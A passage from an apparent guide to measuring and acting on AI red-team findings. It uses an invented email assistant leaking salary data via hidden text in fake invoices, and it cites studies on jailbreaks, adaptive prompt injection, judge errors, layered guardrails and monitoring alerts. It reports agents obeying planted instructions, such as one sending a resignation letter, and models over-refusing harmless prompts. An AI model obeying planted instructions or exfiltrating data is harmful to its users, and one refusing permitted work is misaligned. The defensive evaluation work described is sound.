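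Their clearest example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31 percent for a rival. The researchers generated one response to each harmful request when testing the rival attack, but 392 when testing their own, and had a scoring model choose the most promising of the 392. Even an attack that works only once in 100 tries has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better.

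In their own experiments, Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests under 49 different model settings. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20 percent in almost every setting, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as they increased the randomness of the model's output. This happened because more requests now had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries. They then sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model with no attack, 50 times each at high randomness, and 83 percent of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had reached 88 percent on that model, though with a different judge, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports an attack's success over many tries should first check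 how well repeating the plain request does.

A test can be invalid before anyone sends a prompt if its requests don't clearly break the rules they are meant to break. That earlier comparison used ten requests about political activities that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the rules for one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The equivalent mistake in the email test would be to record a leak when the assistant gives out a colleague's office phone number, which any employee may look up.

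Suppose the invented company now wants to compare its 6 percent with the result of a later test. It has to keep five things the same:

- The attackers need the same goal, because getting the assistant to forward salary data may be much harder than getting it to add a rude line to a summary.
- They need similar skill, time and knowledge of the system. CAISI's jump from 11 to 81 percent came from extra effort against an unchanged model.
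- Each attack needs the same number of tries, and the team must apply the same rule for combining them.
- The model, prompts, tools, filters and settings should match, apart from the change that the company wants to evaluate.
- The same judge should decide what counts as a success, and should be equally accurate on both sets of results.

By this standard, the company can conclude from 6 percent and zero only that these emails sometimes worked and these requests didn't. It can't even conclude that its assistant resists employees better than outsiders, because the two classes had different goals and the testers may have worked much harder on one than on the other.

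Teams don't always need a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming serves as an "existence proof", and one well-documented success is enough to show that a weakness exists. The 12 leaks justify a fix even if the 6 percent figure can't be compared with anything. But knowing that a weakness exists is little help in choosing between systems. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, so a buyer would need the counts to tell them apart.

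### How the judge distorts the rate

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. With thousands of attempts, this *judge* is often another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failure as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the errors combine:

reported rate = (share of real successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate))

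In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time about each. Yet the reported success rates average 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. These averages result if the judge recognises 76 percent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 percent of failures as successes on the first system, against 90 and 30 percent on the second. A single accuracy figure does not show this difference. The judge's error rates can also differ between attack methods, because an attack that makes a model produce confused text may also cause the judge to misclassify it.

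False positives distort the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. If an attack truly works 2 percent of the time, and a judge recognises 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 5 percent of failures as successes, the reported rate will average 6.7 percent, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be mistakes. If an automated judge had identified the invented company's 12 successes, most of them might be false positives.

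Repeated tries give the attacker more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to report a false success. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of failed tries as successes, independently each time, it has a 98 percent chance of reporting at least one success in 392 failed tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this affects published rankings. The researchers multiplied each attack's reported rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of its reported successes that were real. In the case they highlight, the attack with the highest reported rate, which used many random variations of each request, had the lowest rate after the correction. The correction is rough, since a request with a dozen flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. Even so, a ranking that can change this much is a weak basis for choosing what to fix.

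*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) finds that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the judge's one open-ended decision with several simpler tasks. The method deliberately accepts missing some real successes in order to avoid false positives. The experiments used fairly small models and single responses, so it isn't clear how well the method would handle an agent that takes twenty steps through a mailbox. A judge model may also refuse to read harmful material, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* used an uncensored model as its judge to reduce such refusals.

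The invented company mostly doesn't need a judge model to score the fake invoices, because testers can check whether the outside mailbox received the made-up salary data. The direct requests are harder to score. The testers can plant unusual salary figures and search the replies for them, but the search would miss a reply such as "a little over sixty thousand". With only 200 replies, two people can read them all separately and discuss any they score differently.

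In a larger test, people should read every reported success and a random sample of the reported failures. They can then estimate how often the judge recognises real successes and how often it wrongly counts failures as successes. To correct the reported success rate, they subtract the share of failures wrongly counted, then divide by the share of successes recognised minus the share of failures wrongly counted. If the reported rate is 6 percent and the judge recognises 90 percent of successes but wrongly counts 3 percent of failures, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4 percent. The team needs separate error rates for each attack class and each version of the system, as the 46 and 60 percent example shows.

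### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who can send one fake invoice can usually send ten. If each has a 6 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 percent. The uncertainty also grows, with the Wilson interval widening from 3.5 to 10.2 percent for one attempt to about 30 to 66 percent for ten.

Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption, though. Suppose 6 percent of the emails an attacker might write always work and the rest never do. Sending one email, picked at random, ten times has a 6 percent chance of success, while sending ten different ones has about a 46 percent chance. Earlier attempts can also change the odds of later ones. An employee who has rejected two odd requests may look harder at the third, and an analyst who notices one invoice can block the sender. An attacker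 who learns from each failure, however, may do better on the tenth attempt than on the first.

CAISI's testers tried five malicious tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 percent with one try to 80 percent with 25. Under the simple formula, which treats each try as independent, it would have risen to nearly 100 percent. The increase was probably smaller because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and repetition made little difference to those that almost always or almost never worked.

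Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for such differences by giving each harmful request its own fixed chance of success. They describe how these chances vary across requests using a *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, and the overall success rate climbs slowly as the attacker keeps trying. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler baseline.

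Their model gives a lower figure for the email assistant. With an average chance of 6 percent and α set to 0.4, a value from one of their simulations, at least one of ten tries with the same email would succeed about 33 percent of the time. The figure would be 46 percent if the tries were independent and every email had the same chance. The company would need to test each email repeatedly to find its own α, which is one more reason to record which email each attempt used.

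Repeated tries can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Feng and colleagues found that one method had a lower success rate than another against GPT-4.1-mini on a single try, but a higher one by 15 tries. A company should choose the number of tries to match what a real attacker could manage before someone noticed. That might be dozens for emails from strangers, but one or two for an attack that needs a stolen employee account.

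*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if every try succeeds, so the success rate falls as the number of tries grows. This helps identify reliable attacks, which suit an intruder who will get only one chance. A defender who used the rule to judge overall risk would badly underestimate it, because the invented emails would score almost zero over ten tries despite having a substantial chance of leaking the salary data.

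### Weighing success by its consequences

An average success rate across several attack goals can hide which attacks matter most. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious script, and stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average of 57 percent didn't show that running the script both succeeded often and had serious consequences. The file theft succeeded less often, but CAISI warned against dismissing it for that reason.

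It helps to record the harm separately from the attack class. MITRE, for example, lists financial harm separately from the injection techniques that might lead to it. In the invented test, indirect prompt injection through the same hidden text could make the assistant write a silly summary or put an attacker's bank details into a reply to a customer.

Suppose the silly summary appears in half of all attempts and costs an employee two euros' worth of time, while the false bank details get through in 1 attempt out of 200 and cost 40,000 euros. The average loss per attempt is one euro for the summary and 200 euros for the bank details. The second figure is uncertain because one success in 200 has a Wilson interval of about 0.09 to 2.8 percent, or an average loss of roughly 35 to 1,100 euros. But even the low end is far above one euro, so the company can put the bank details first without waiting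 for a more precise rate.

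## Which controls held and which failed?

In the invented test, 188 of the 200 fake invoices failed to get any salary data out of the company. A failed attempt is no evidence about the controls it never reached, so these failures don't show that every control worked 188 times.

Reviewers can easily credit the wrong control, as Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They tested guardrails, which are filters that check each request and replace the model's answer with a fixed refusal if the request seems harmful. When they sent 100 harmful requests as pictures of text, a system whose guardrail could read images refused all 100, and a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals. The text-only guardrail never received the pictures, so all 91 of the second system's refusals came from the model, though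 the totals alone would make the two guardrails look about equally good. If the second system's owner later switched to a more compliant model, most of the protection could disappear even though the guardrail hadn't changed.

An attack can also stall without the defenders noticing. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a conventional red-team test of a federal organisation. The team took over one part of the network but lacked the credentials to move from there into the Windows part. It got in through phishing instead, and the defenders didn't detect the team at any point in the first phase. Anyone who looked only at the failed route might have thought the defences were in decent shape.

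### What each control is for

It's fair to judge a control only by what it was meant to do. Preventive controls, such as the invented company's input filter and its training of the model, should keep an attack from working at all. The permission limit is a limiting control, which restricts what the model can do if an attacker fools it. Alerts are meant to detect attacks, so an email getting through doesn't by itself mean they failed. Response is whatever people then do, such as blocking a sender or switching the assistant off.

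For detection and response, the teams can go through the attack one step at a time and ask four questions:

- Did the system record data about this step?
- Did a detection rule match it?
- Did the match raise an alert that reached a person?
- Did that person act in time?

*From Findings to Fixes* (2026), a guide from the security-testing company SpecterOps, recommends similar questions because each answer points to a specific repair. Reviewing the rule separately from the alert is useful because some rules only write a line in a log, and others send alerts to an inbox that nobody reads.

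Here are the answers for the invented invoice that arrived at 14:02:

| Step | Recorded? | Rule matched? | Alert raised? | Someone acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Yes, with its filter score | No, the score was too low | No | No |
| The assistant searches for salary data and prepares an outgoing message | Yes | Yes | Yes, at 14:06 | An analyst closed it as harmless at 14:40 |
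| The permission limit holds the message | Yes | Yes | Only to the employee | The employee refused to send it |

The gap in the last row is easy to overlook. The employee refused to send a message they had never asked for, which was a very clear sign of an attack, but the blue team didn't hear about it. Also, by 14:40 even the right decision from the analyst might have come too late.

SpecterOps points out that attacks on AI systems leave different traces from conventional attacks, for example in the queries that fetch documents for a model, and that most organisations haven't built detection for these traces yet. In a first AI engagement, the teams should expect to find fairly often that an attack wasn't recorded.

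### The 200 emails, layer by layer

The filter came first and stopped 120 of the 200 invented emails. The model then ignored the hidden instructions in 50 of the remaining 80, and the permission limit blocked 18 of the 30 that were left. The other 12 succeeded, and alerts fired on 3 of them.

| Layer | Attempts that reached it | Stopped or detected | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
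| Input filter | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53–67% |
| Trained model | 80 | 50 | 62.5% | 52–72% |
| Permission limit | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Alerts, on successful attacks | 12 | 3 | 25% | 9–53% |

Each layer's rate is the share of attempts reaching it that it stopped. Dividing by all 200 attempts instead would give the permission limit a rate of 9 percent and make it look almost useless, although it stopped most of the attempts that reached it. Multiplying the shares that got through each layer gives the overall attack success rate (0.4 × 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 percent). The Wilson intervals are wider for later layers because fewer attempts reached them.

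The permission limit's 60 percent measures how often the volunteers playing employees refused a message. The software held all 30 outgoing messages and asked for approval, and the volunteers refused 18 and approved 12. Volunteers who know they are in a test may well be more careful than an employee hurrying through their inbox.

The alert figure is also incomplete because it covers only the 12 successful attempts. The assistant behaved just as suspiciously in the 18 blocked attempts, and the alert at 14:06 came from one of them. The blue team should calculate the detection rate across all 30.

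These rates mean little without the number of ordinary emails that the same controls blocked or delayed, because a filter that blocked every message would score 100 percent.

### Why a layer's rate doesn't show how it would do alone

The model ignored the attacks in 62.5 percent of the 80 emails that the filter let through. The 120 emails that the filter caught may have been very different, so the table doesn't show how the model would have done on all 200. If the filter mostly caught crude attacks, the model might have ignored 110 of those 120, which would make its overall rate 80 percent. If the filter caught the most forceful instructions, the model might have ignored only 30 of them, which would make its overall rate 40 percent.

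Testing a model only on attacks that get past detectors can overstate how well it resists attacks, and a public contest provides evidence of this. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant, and the researchers recorded what the model did even when a detector had flagged the email. In the main phase, the model tried to send the attacker's message in about 34,000 of 183,000 flagged attempts (19 percent) and about 7,200 of 180,000 unflagged attempts (4 percent). Testing it only behind the detectors would have given a resistance rate of 96 percent, compared with about 89 percent across all attempts. The researchers see a trade-off for attackers, because disguising an instruction well enough to escape detection makes the model less likely to follow it. The counts combine two older models and several detectors and difficulty levels,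 so the mix may account for part of the gap.

A layer can also change the next layer's input. In an experiment in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), 95 percent of malicious content from a tool got past the model without a warning label, but the model refused all of it when a label marked it as malicious. If the invented company's filter adds warnings to doubtful emails as well as blocking bad ones, the model's score partly depends on the filter.

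### Replaying the attacks with layers off

The company can measure what each layer contributes by replaying the same 200 emails in a test copy with different controls switched off. It should begin with everything on, because even an unchanged system won't exactly repeat its first results. It can then switch off one layer at a time to see how much the system depends on each, and run each layer alone to see how it does without the others.

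Suppose the company replays the test with the filter off. The model ignores 90 of the 120 emails that the filter used to stop and follows the other 30. The volunteers refuse 18 of the resulting messages and approve 12, so total leaks rise from 12 to 24. The filter therefore stopped 120 emails but prevented only 12 leaks, because the model or the volunteers would have stopped the other 108. Without the filter, the model ignores 140 of the 200 emails, or 70 percent, compared with 62.5 percent of the emails that got past the filter.

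Some layers are hard to remove. The engineering team can't switch off a model's training, so it would need an earlier version of the model, which may differ in other ways. The approval step needs new volunteers for each run, since people who have already seen a fake invoice will recognise the next one.

A team that switches off a control to measure its effect also has to decide how the system will handle the cases that control would have judged. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined a security gateway from their own research group, whose early layers settle clear cases and send doubtful ones to an AI classifier. Across 25,000 prompts, switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions if the gateway allowed the doubtful cases, 135 if it left them unresolved, and only 12 if it followed its own rule for a missing classifier.

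They then left the classifier connected but fixed its answer, first to "malicious" and then to "benign". The two settings led to different decisions on only 152 prompts. All 152 were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position couldn't have done better than one that always answered "malicious". Installing a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions. The researchers recommend that anyone who reports such a test describe the traffic that reached the layer, explain how they switched the layer off, and include a run with its answer fixed. For the email filter, that would mean one run in which it passes every message it examines and another in which it stops them all.

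#### When layers share blind spots

If two layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1 percent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested this assumption on 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5 percent would together have missed 1.1 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but they missed 5.2 percent. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4 percent alone but only 1.3 percent when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4 percent expected from unrelated mistakes. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but didn't improve a group of three judges, which already caught the additional actions. Nobody adapted the attacks to the defences in this study, so the combined miss rate may be higher against a determined attacker.

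A replay also can't show what the attackers would have written without the filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards one at a time and then attacked all seven together. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through the full set than the separate measurements predicted. The full set also refused 83 percent of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60 percent. They used two old models, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. Still, replays are best for finding out which layer blocked the attacks in this test, and a fresh attack on the complete system is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve.

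### From a finding to its root cause

Knowing which layer failed doesn't explain why it failed. SpecterOps contrasts two descriptions of the same conventional attack. The surface-level description is that the red team took an administrator's credentials from a compromised workstation and used them to enter the company's cloud systems. The root-cause description is that the company had given powerful cloud roles to accounts controlled by its office network, so an attacker who took over the right account there could enter the cloud without breaking into it separately. A manager who read the first description might clean the workstation and change the password, but the next attacker would use another workstation.

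A surface-level finding for the invented assistant would be "A fake invoice with hidden text made the assistant forward salary data to an outside address." The obvious reaction is to teach the filter to spot hidden text. Suppose the teams then discover that the approval screen shows only the recipient and the subject line. A better finding would be:

> The assistant can read a stranger's email, search the whole mailbox and prepare an outgoing message in one task. The only barrier outside the model is an approval screen that doesn't show what the message contains.

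This version also explains why a calendar invitation might work as well as an invoice. It still needs the 12 leaks as evidence, because SpecterOps gives more weight to damage the red team demonstrated than to a weakness that might be exploitable.

The ECB wants root causes to cover people, processes and technology, and asks defenders to consider weaknesses in governance. In the invented company, the designers may have shortened the approval screen without asking anyone in security, after employees complained about long prompts. If so, the same habit could produce another weak screen in the next product.

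When a control fails, it is hard to know how far back to trace the cause, but it seems sensible to stop at the deepest cause that someone in the organisation has the power to change. "The model obeyed the email" is too shallow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to the lack of any reliable boundary between instructions and data inside a language model. That may be the deepest cause, but an email company can't repair it.

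The teams can test a proposed root cause. They could show the 30 held messages to new volunteers on a screen that displays the full text. If the volunteers still approve about 12 of them, the short screen wasn't the main problem.

### Four ways a control can fail

"The control failed" covers several situations that need different repairs.

| What happened | Sign in the records | Example from the invented test |
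|---|---|---|
| The control was missing | Nothing examined the step | Nobody tells the blue team when an employee refuses a message |
| It was misconfigured | It ran, but its settings excluded the attack | The alert rule requires a message straight after the search, and the assistant wrote a summary in between |
| The attack bypassed it | It examined the attack as intended and misjudged it | The filter read a fake invoice and scored it as harmless |
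| It worked, but someone ignored it | It gave the right signal, and nobody acted on it | The analyst closed the alert at 14:06 as harmless |

A missing control can look like a bypassed one. Zhang and colleagues told the two apart by testing text-only guardrails with harmless pictures as well as harmful ones. The guardrails blocked none of either, so the problem was that they had no access to the pictures, not that they were misclassifying them. More examples of harmful requests wouldn't have helped, because the guardrails needed a way to process images.

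The engineering team can tell a misconfigured control from a bypassed one by rerunning the attack with the settings the designers intended. Suppose the team finds in the logs that the assistant wrote a summary between the search and the message in all nine successful attacks that raised no alert. If a rule with a longer time window catches all nine, the alert was misconfigured. If some attacks still raise no alert, there is a second problem.

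The 12 approvals are harder to classify. The screen showed only the recipient and subject line, so "misconfigured" is a fairer label than "ignored," and training employees to be more careful would do little good. "Ignored" would fit if the screen had clearly shown the salary figures and the volunteers had clicked anyway. Even when the label fits, it shouldn't imply blame. An analyst who closes a real alert may have closed 200 false ones that week, in which case the root cause is the false alerts.

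### "Held" against whom?

A retrospective that says a control held should always describe the attacker. For the invented filter, an accurate entry would be "stopped 120 of 200 emails that the red team wrote in two weeks, without seeing the filter's scores". With more time or access to the scores, the same team might have got many more through.

In the contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, teams that eventually beat a text classifier failed 89 times on average before their first success. Against a language model acting as judge, the average was 506. A few very persistent teams probably raised both averages, but either defence could easily have appeared to hold in a short test.

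Whether a control holds depends partly on the attacker's ability. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks by teams of AI agents on Google's models in 100 simulated tasks. When the attacking agents ran on either of two weaker models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in every task. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, it withstood 150 attempts in 87 tasks, but only 66 tasks remained unbroken after the full budget of up to 320 attempts. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the planted instructions asked for actions that weren't necessarily harmful, so these figures measure how well the model ignores planted instructions, not how safe a finished product is.

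A larger search budget doesn't always produce a stronger attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, one guard model let through 3 percent of attacks from one automated method and 19 percent from another with a thirtieth of the budget.

#### Retesting published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and attempts to make models break their own rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used fixed lists of known attacks or automated methods not tailored to the defence. The retest used *adaptive* attackers, who change their approach to suit each defence, and they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. On a selected set of tasks, an automated attack succeeded on 69 percent, and human testers collectively succeeded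 on all of them.

These attackers had a lot of computing power and sometimes more information than an outsider would. The researchers also tested different defences on different tasks, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The researchers still see some value in filters that stop unsophisticated attacks. But they conclude that a test the defence survives can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", which is also a good way to read "held" in a retrospective.

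Later experiments mostly agree on the direction of the effect, but not always on its size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences for a small model. The highest attack success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones, so the defences were much weaker but far from failing completely.

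Two tests found defences that held, and both relied on ordinary program code outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but when the application's code checked the model's replies, nothing leaked in 15,000 attempts. The attacker was trying to extract secrets planted in the system, which are probably easier to recognise in a reply than loosely worded salary information.

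Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies fixed permission rules to an agent's actions. Progent cut attack success from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. They used a weak model and only one adaptive attack template, and they call the result a single small data point. The result offers some support for the invented company's decision to put a permission limit behind the model, but that limit leaves the final decision to a person, while Progent's rules don't.

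*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but people expect a defence to work across many models and against every adaptation. This is a reasonable criticism of how the field gives credit, and a defence that a well-funded laboratory can break may still stop most of the attacks that a small company receives. The company still needs to record which attackers the defence stopped, how hard they tried, and who might try harder, because real attackers don't have to follow fair test conditions.

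## How do the findings change defences, tests and playbooks?

The most important finding from the invented company's retrospective is that a stranger's email can make the assistant leak salary data, and that the approval screen doesn't show employees what they are sending. All three teams accept the finding, but nobody has changed anything yet.

### Giving the finding an owner and a deadline

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025), written for financial firms, makes one manager responsible for the whole plan and gives each finding its own owner. The email finding shows why both roles are useful. Designers handle the approval screen, engineers the model and the blue team the alerts, so if the finding were assigned to "engineering and security", each could wait for the other to start. The company should name one owner, probably the engineer in charge of the assistant's tools,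 who can delegate parts of the work but is accountable for all of it. The manager steps in when that engineer needs time from a team with other priorities.

The ECB tells firms to list findings by how critical they are and to set deadlines to match, but it gives no formula. Expected loss is a good starting point. It also makes sense to consider how little an attacker needs, since far more people can send an email than steal an employee's account. Another factor is how many other attacks the same repair would stop. For example, a better approval screen would also help against malicious calendar invitations, which nobody has tested yet.

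A serious finding often needs two deadlines, one for a stopgap and one for a proper fix. The invented company can switch off all sending to outside addresses on the day of the meeting and allow four weeks for the proper fix. The stopgap also needs an end date, because employees who relied on the feature will start pasting confidential emails into another AI tool.

Firms can decide not to fix a finding straight away. The ECB allows this if the firm is willing to bear the risk or if the cost would greatly outweigh the benefit, and it expects a written justification. The invented company might accept that hidden text can produce a silly summary. Its record should give the measured success rate, the reason, the date of the next review and the name of the person who accepted the risk. That person should be whoever is responsible for the system's risks, as with disputes about seriousness. Acceptance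 should lapse when the facts change. A silly summary is harmless while only people read it, but the risk is much greater once another program starts creating payments from it.

### Four changes from one finding

A firm needs to fix both the flaw that the red team found and the process that allowed it. In the ECB's example of an unpatched computer, the firm has to patch the machine and repair the process that let it go unpatched. For the email assistant, this means improving the approval screen and stopping designers from shortening security screens without asking anyone in security.

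OWASP's draft red-teaming manual, released for public comment in mid-2026, adds two more outputs, the detection rules and automated tests that teams build from successful attacks. According to NeuralTrust, the draft's measures for scoring results also include the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and *pass@k*, which here means the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Teams can compare results from before and after a fix more easily if they use the same measures for both.

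With the repair itself and a change to the written instructions, that makes four outputs. For the invented finding, they could look like this:

| Output | What changes | Who does it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| System change | The assistant loses the ability that the attack depends on | Engineering team | A retest with old and new attacks |
| Detection rule | An alert fires if a salary search and an outside message occur in the same task, whatever happens in between | Blue team | The nine leaks that raised no alert now raise one, and a week of normal mail produces few false alarms |
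| Regression test | Stored attacks run against new versions of the assistant | Engineering and red teams | The test fails on the old version and passes on the repaired one |
| Playbook edit | Analysts get new instructions for this alert | Blue team | An analyst who missed the retrospective can follow them |

Teams often run a new regression test only on the repaired system, where it passes. The easiest way to check that the test detects the flaw is to run it once on the old, vulnerable version too, where it should fail.

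### When a fix memorises its test

The company's engineers first try the quickest repair they can think of, retraining the model on the emails that leaked data. Suppose the 12 leaks came from ten different emails, two of which worked twice. The red team sends each of the ten to the retrained assistant five more times, and all 50 attempts fail. It then writes 30 new emails that exploit the same weakness and sends each five times. Of these 150 attempts, 9 leak salary data, the same 6 percent rate as in the original test.

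The model probably learned to recognise ten emails without learning to ignore instructions from strangers, a failure known in machine learning as *overfitting*. Filters can overfit too. A filter that looks for white text on a white background will miss the same instruction in letters one pixel high.

Pooling the two groups in a summary could hide the problem. The combined rate is 9 successes in 200, or 4.5 percent, so somebody would probably report that the fix had cut the risk by a quarter.

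The numbers are small, though, so memorisation is likely but not certain. If the old and new emails had the same chance of success, all nine leaks would still fall among the new ones about 7 percent of the time. The 50 failures are also weak evidence on their own, since they are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6 percent. The company doesn't have to settle this before deciding what to do, because nine new leaks are enough to keep the finding open.

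The retraining may still have helped. The red team knows the assistant better than it did in the first test, so its new emails may be stronger, and a 6 percent success rate for strong attacks could be an improvement. To find out, the team can send the same 30 emails to the old version. If that version leaks data in 25 of 150 attempts, the retraining helped a good deal. If it leaks data in 9 or 10, the retraining probably taught the model very little beyond those ten emails. This comparison is a good reason to keep the old version until the finding closes.

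#### Holding attacks back

The new emails were useful because the engineers had never seen them. A team can plan for this by writing *held-back variants*, attacks on the same weakness as the recorded ones, which the red team keeps from whoever builds the fix. CAISI's testers held back some of their tasks for a similar reason.

The red team should write the variants before the engineers start work on the fix, so that knowledge of the fix doesn't influence the variants. The team can change where the instruction is hidden, the language, the sender's story and the data the email asks for. The goal should stay about as hard to achieve and as harmful as before, so an email that only tries to add a rude word to a summary doesn't count as a variant.

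Splitting the emails at random is an easy mistake. If the red team wrote eight versions of an overdue invoice and four go to the engineers, the other four are hardly new, so all eight should go to the same side. It's even better to hold back one whole technique, such as every attack that uses an attachment, and report its result separately.

Held-back attacks become less useful for testing as they are reused. After the failed retest, the engineers will reasonably want to see the emails behind the nine leaks. Once they have, those emails belong with the training material, and the next retest needs new ones. Seeing only the scores has the same effect more slowly. If the engineers try twenty versions of the model and keep whichever does best on the held-back set, they have fitted the model to that set without reading any of its emails. The red team also has to keep the retest's logs out of the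 company's training data.

Even fresh variants come from the same few people and reflect their habits. For a finding this serious, the company should also let someone who knows how the fix works attack it freely. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to beat most of the defences they retested.

### Checking that ordinary tasks still work

Genuine business email is full of instructions. A supplier writes "please forward this to your accounts department", and a conference organiser asks for a reply by Friday. A model that has just learned to reject instructions in email may start ignoring these as well, and repeating the attack test wouldn't reveal the problem.

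So the retest needs a second set of tasks with no attack in them. Some should be everyday work, such as summarising a long thread. Others should be harmless emails that look a bit like attacks. Suppose the invented company has 100 tasks of the first kind and 50 of the second:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks completed | 96 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmless lookalikes handled correctly | 46 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

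If the company had tested only everyday tasks, it would have thought that the retraining had not made the assistant worse. But the assistant now mishandles more than a third of the lookalikes, the messages that most resemble an attack, and an accounts department may get dozens of those a day.

The owner should decide how large a loss is acceptable before seeing the results. Otherwise, people who have spent weeks on a fix will tend to play down whatever it broke. As with the attacks, the engineers shouldn't tune the fix on the tasks used to evaluate it.

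### Two published cycles

AI model developers repeat this sequence of attack, repair and retest many times. Two have described how they do it, but neither description includes everything an outsider would need to judge the fixes.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) covers a family of small language models. The tests dealt with harmful content, such as hate speech and help with phishing, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks like the fake invoice. Each round of the "break-fix" cycle had five stages:

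1. The developers assembled training data, some of it in response to the red team's earlier reports.
2. They trained the model on it.
3. They ran automated tests to choose which versions to send to the red team.
4. An independent red team attacked those versions.
5. The weaknesses it found, together with the automated results, guided the next round of training.

The red team imitated two kinds of user, one who simply asked for harmful content and one who tried publicly known tricks to get round the model's refusals. Software generated and scored many of the attacks, and people checked the scores.

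After several rounds, the models gave 75 percent fewer harmful responses on average to a set of prompts that the red team had used. It's hard to know how much of this large drop would carry over to new attacks. The red team's reports had shaped the training data, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it kept the prompts behind the 75 percent figure out of training. If it didn't, part of the drop could be memorisation, like the 0 out of 50 in the invented retest. Microsoft also says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round typically can. That's plausible, but the 75 percent figure compares models with and without safety training, so it doesn't show how much the repetition added.

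Microsoft checked for excessive caution with a public set of 250 harmless prompts, and the three finished models wrongly refused between 12 and 26 percent of them. Some of these refusals were probably avoidable, because a Llama 3 model refused only 2 percent of the harmless prompts and 82 percent of the harmful ones in the same collection. The medium-sized Phi-3 model refused 12 percent and 79 percent.

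A later model in the family, Phi-3.5-MoE, withstood well-known tricks in all four languages tested. But the red team got it to produce sexual and violent content in every language by building up a role-play over several messages.

The second account, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), covers a product much closer to the email assistant. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for its user. OpenAI built an automated attacker by training a language model with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Before finalising an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that outsiders never see. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again.

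In one attack found during testing, a malicious email sat in the user's inbox until the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

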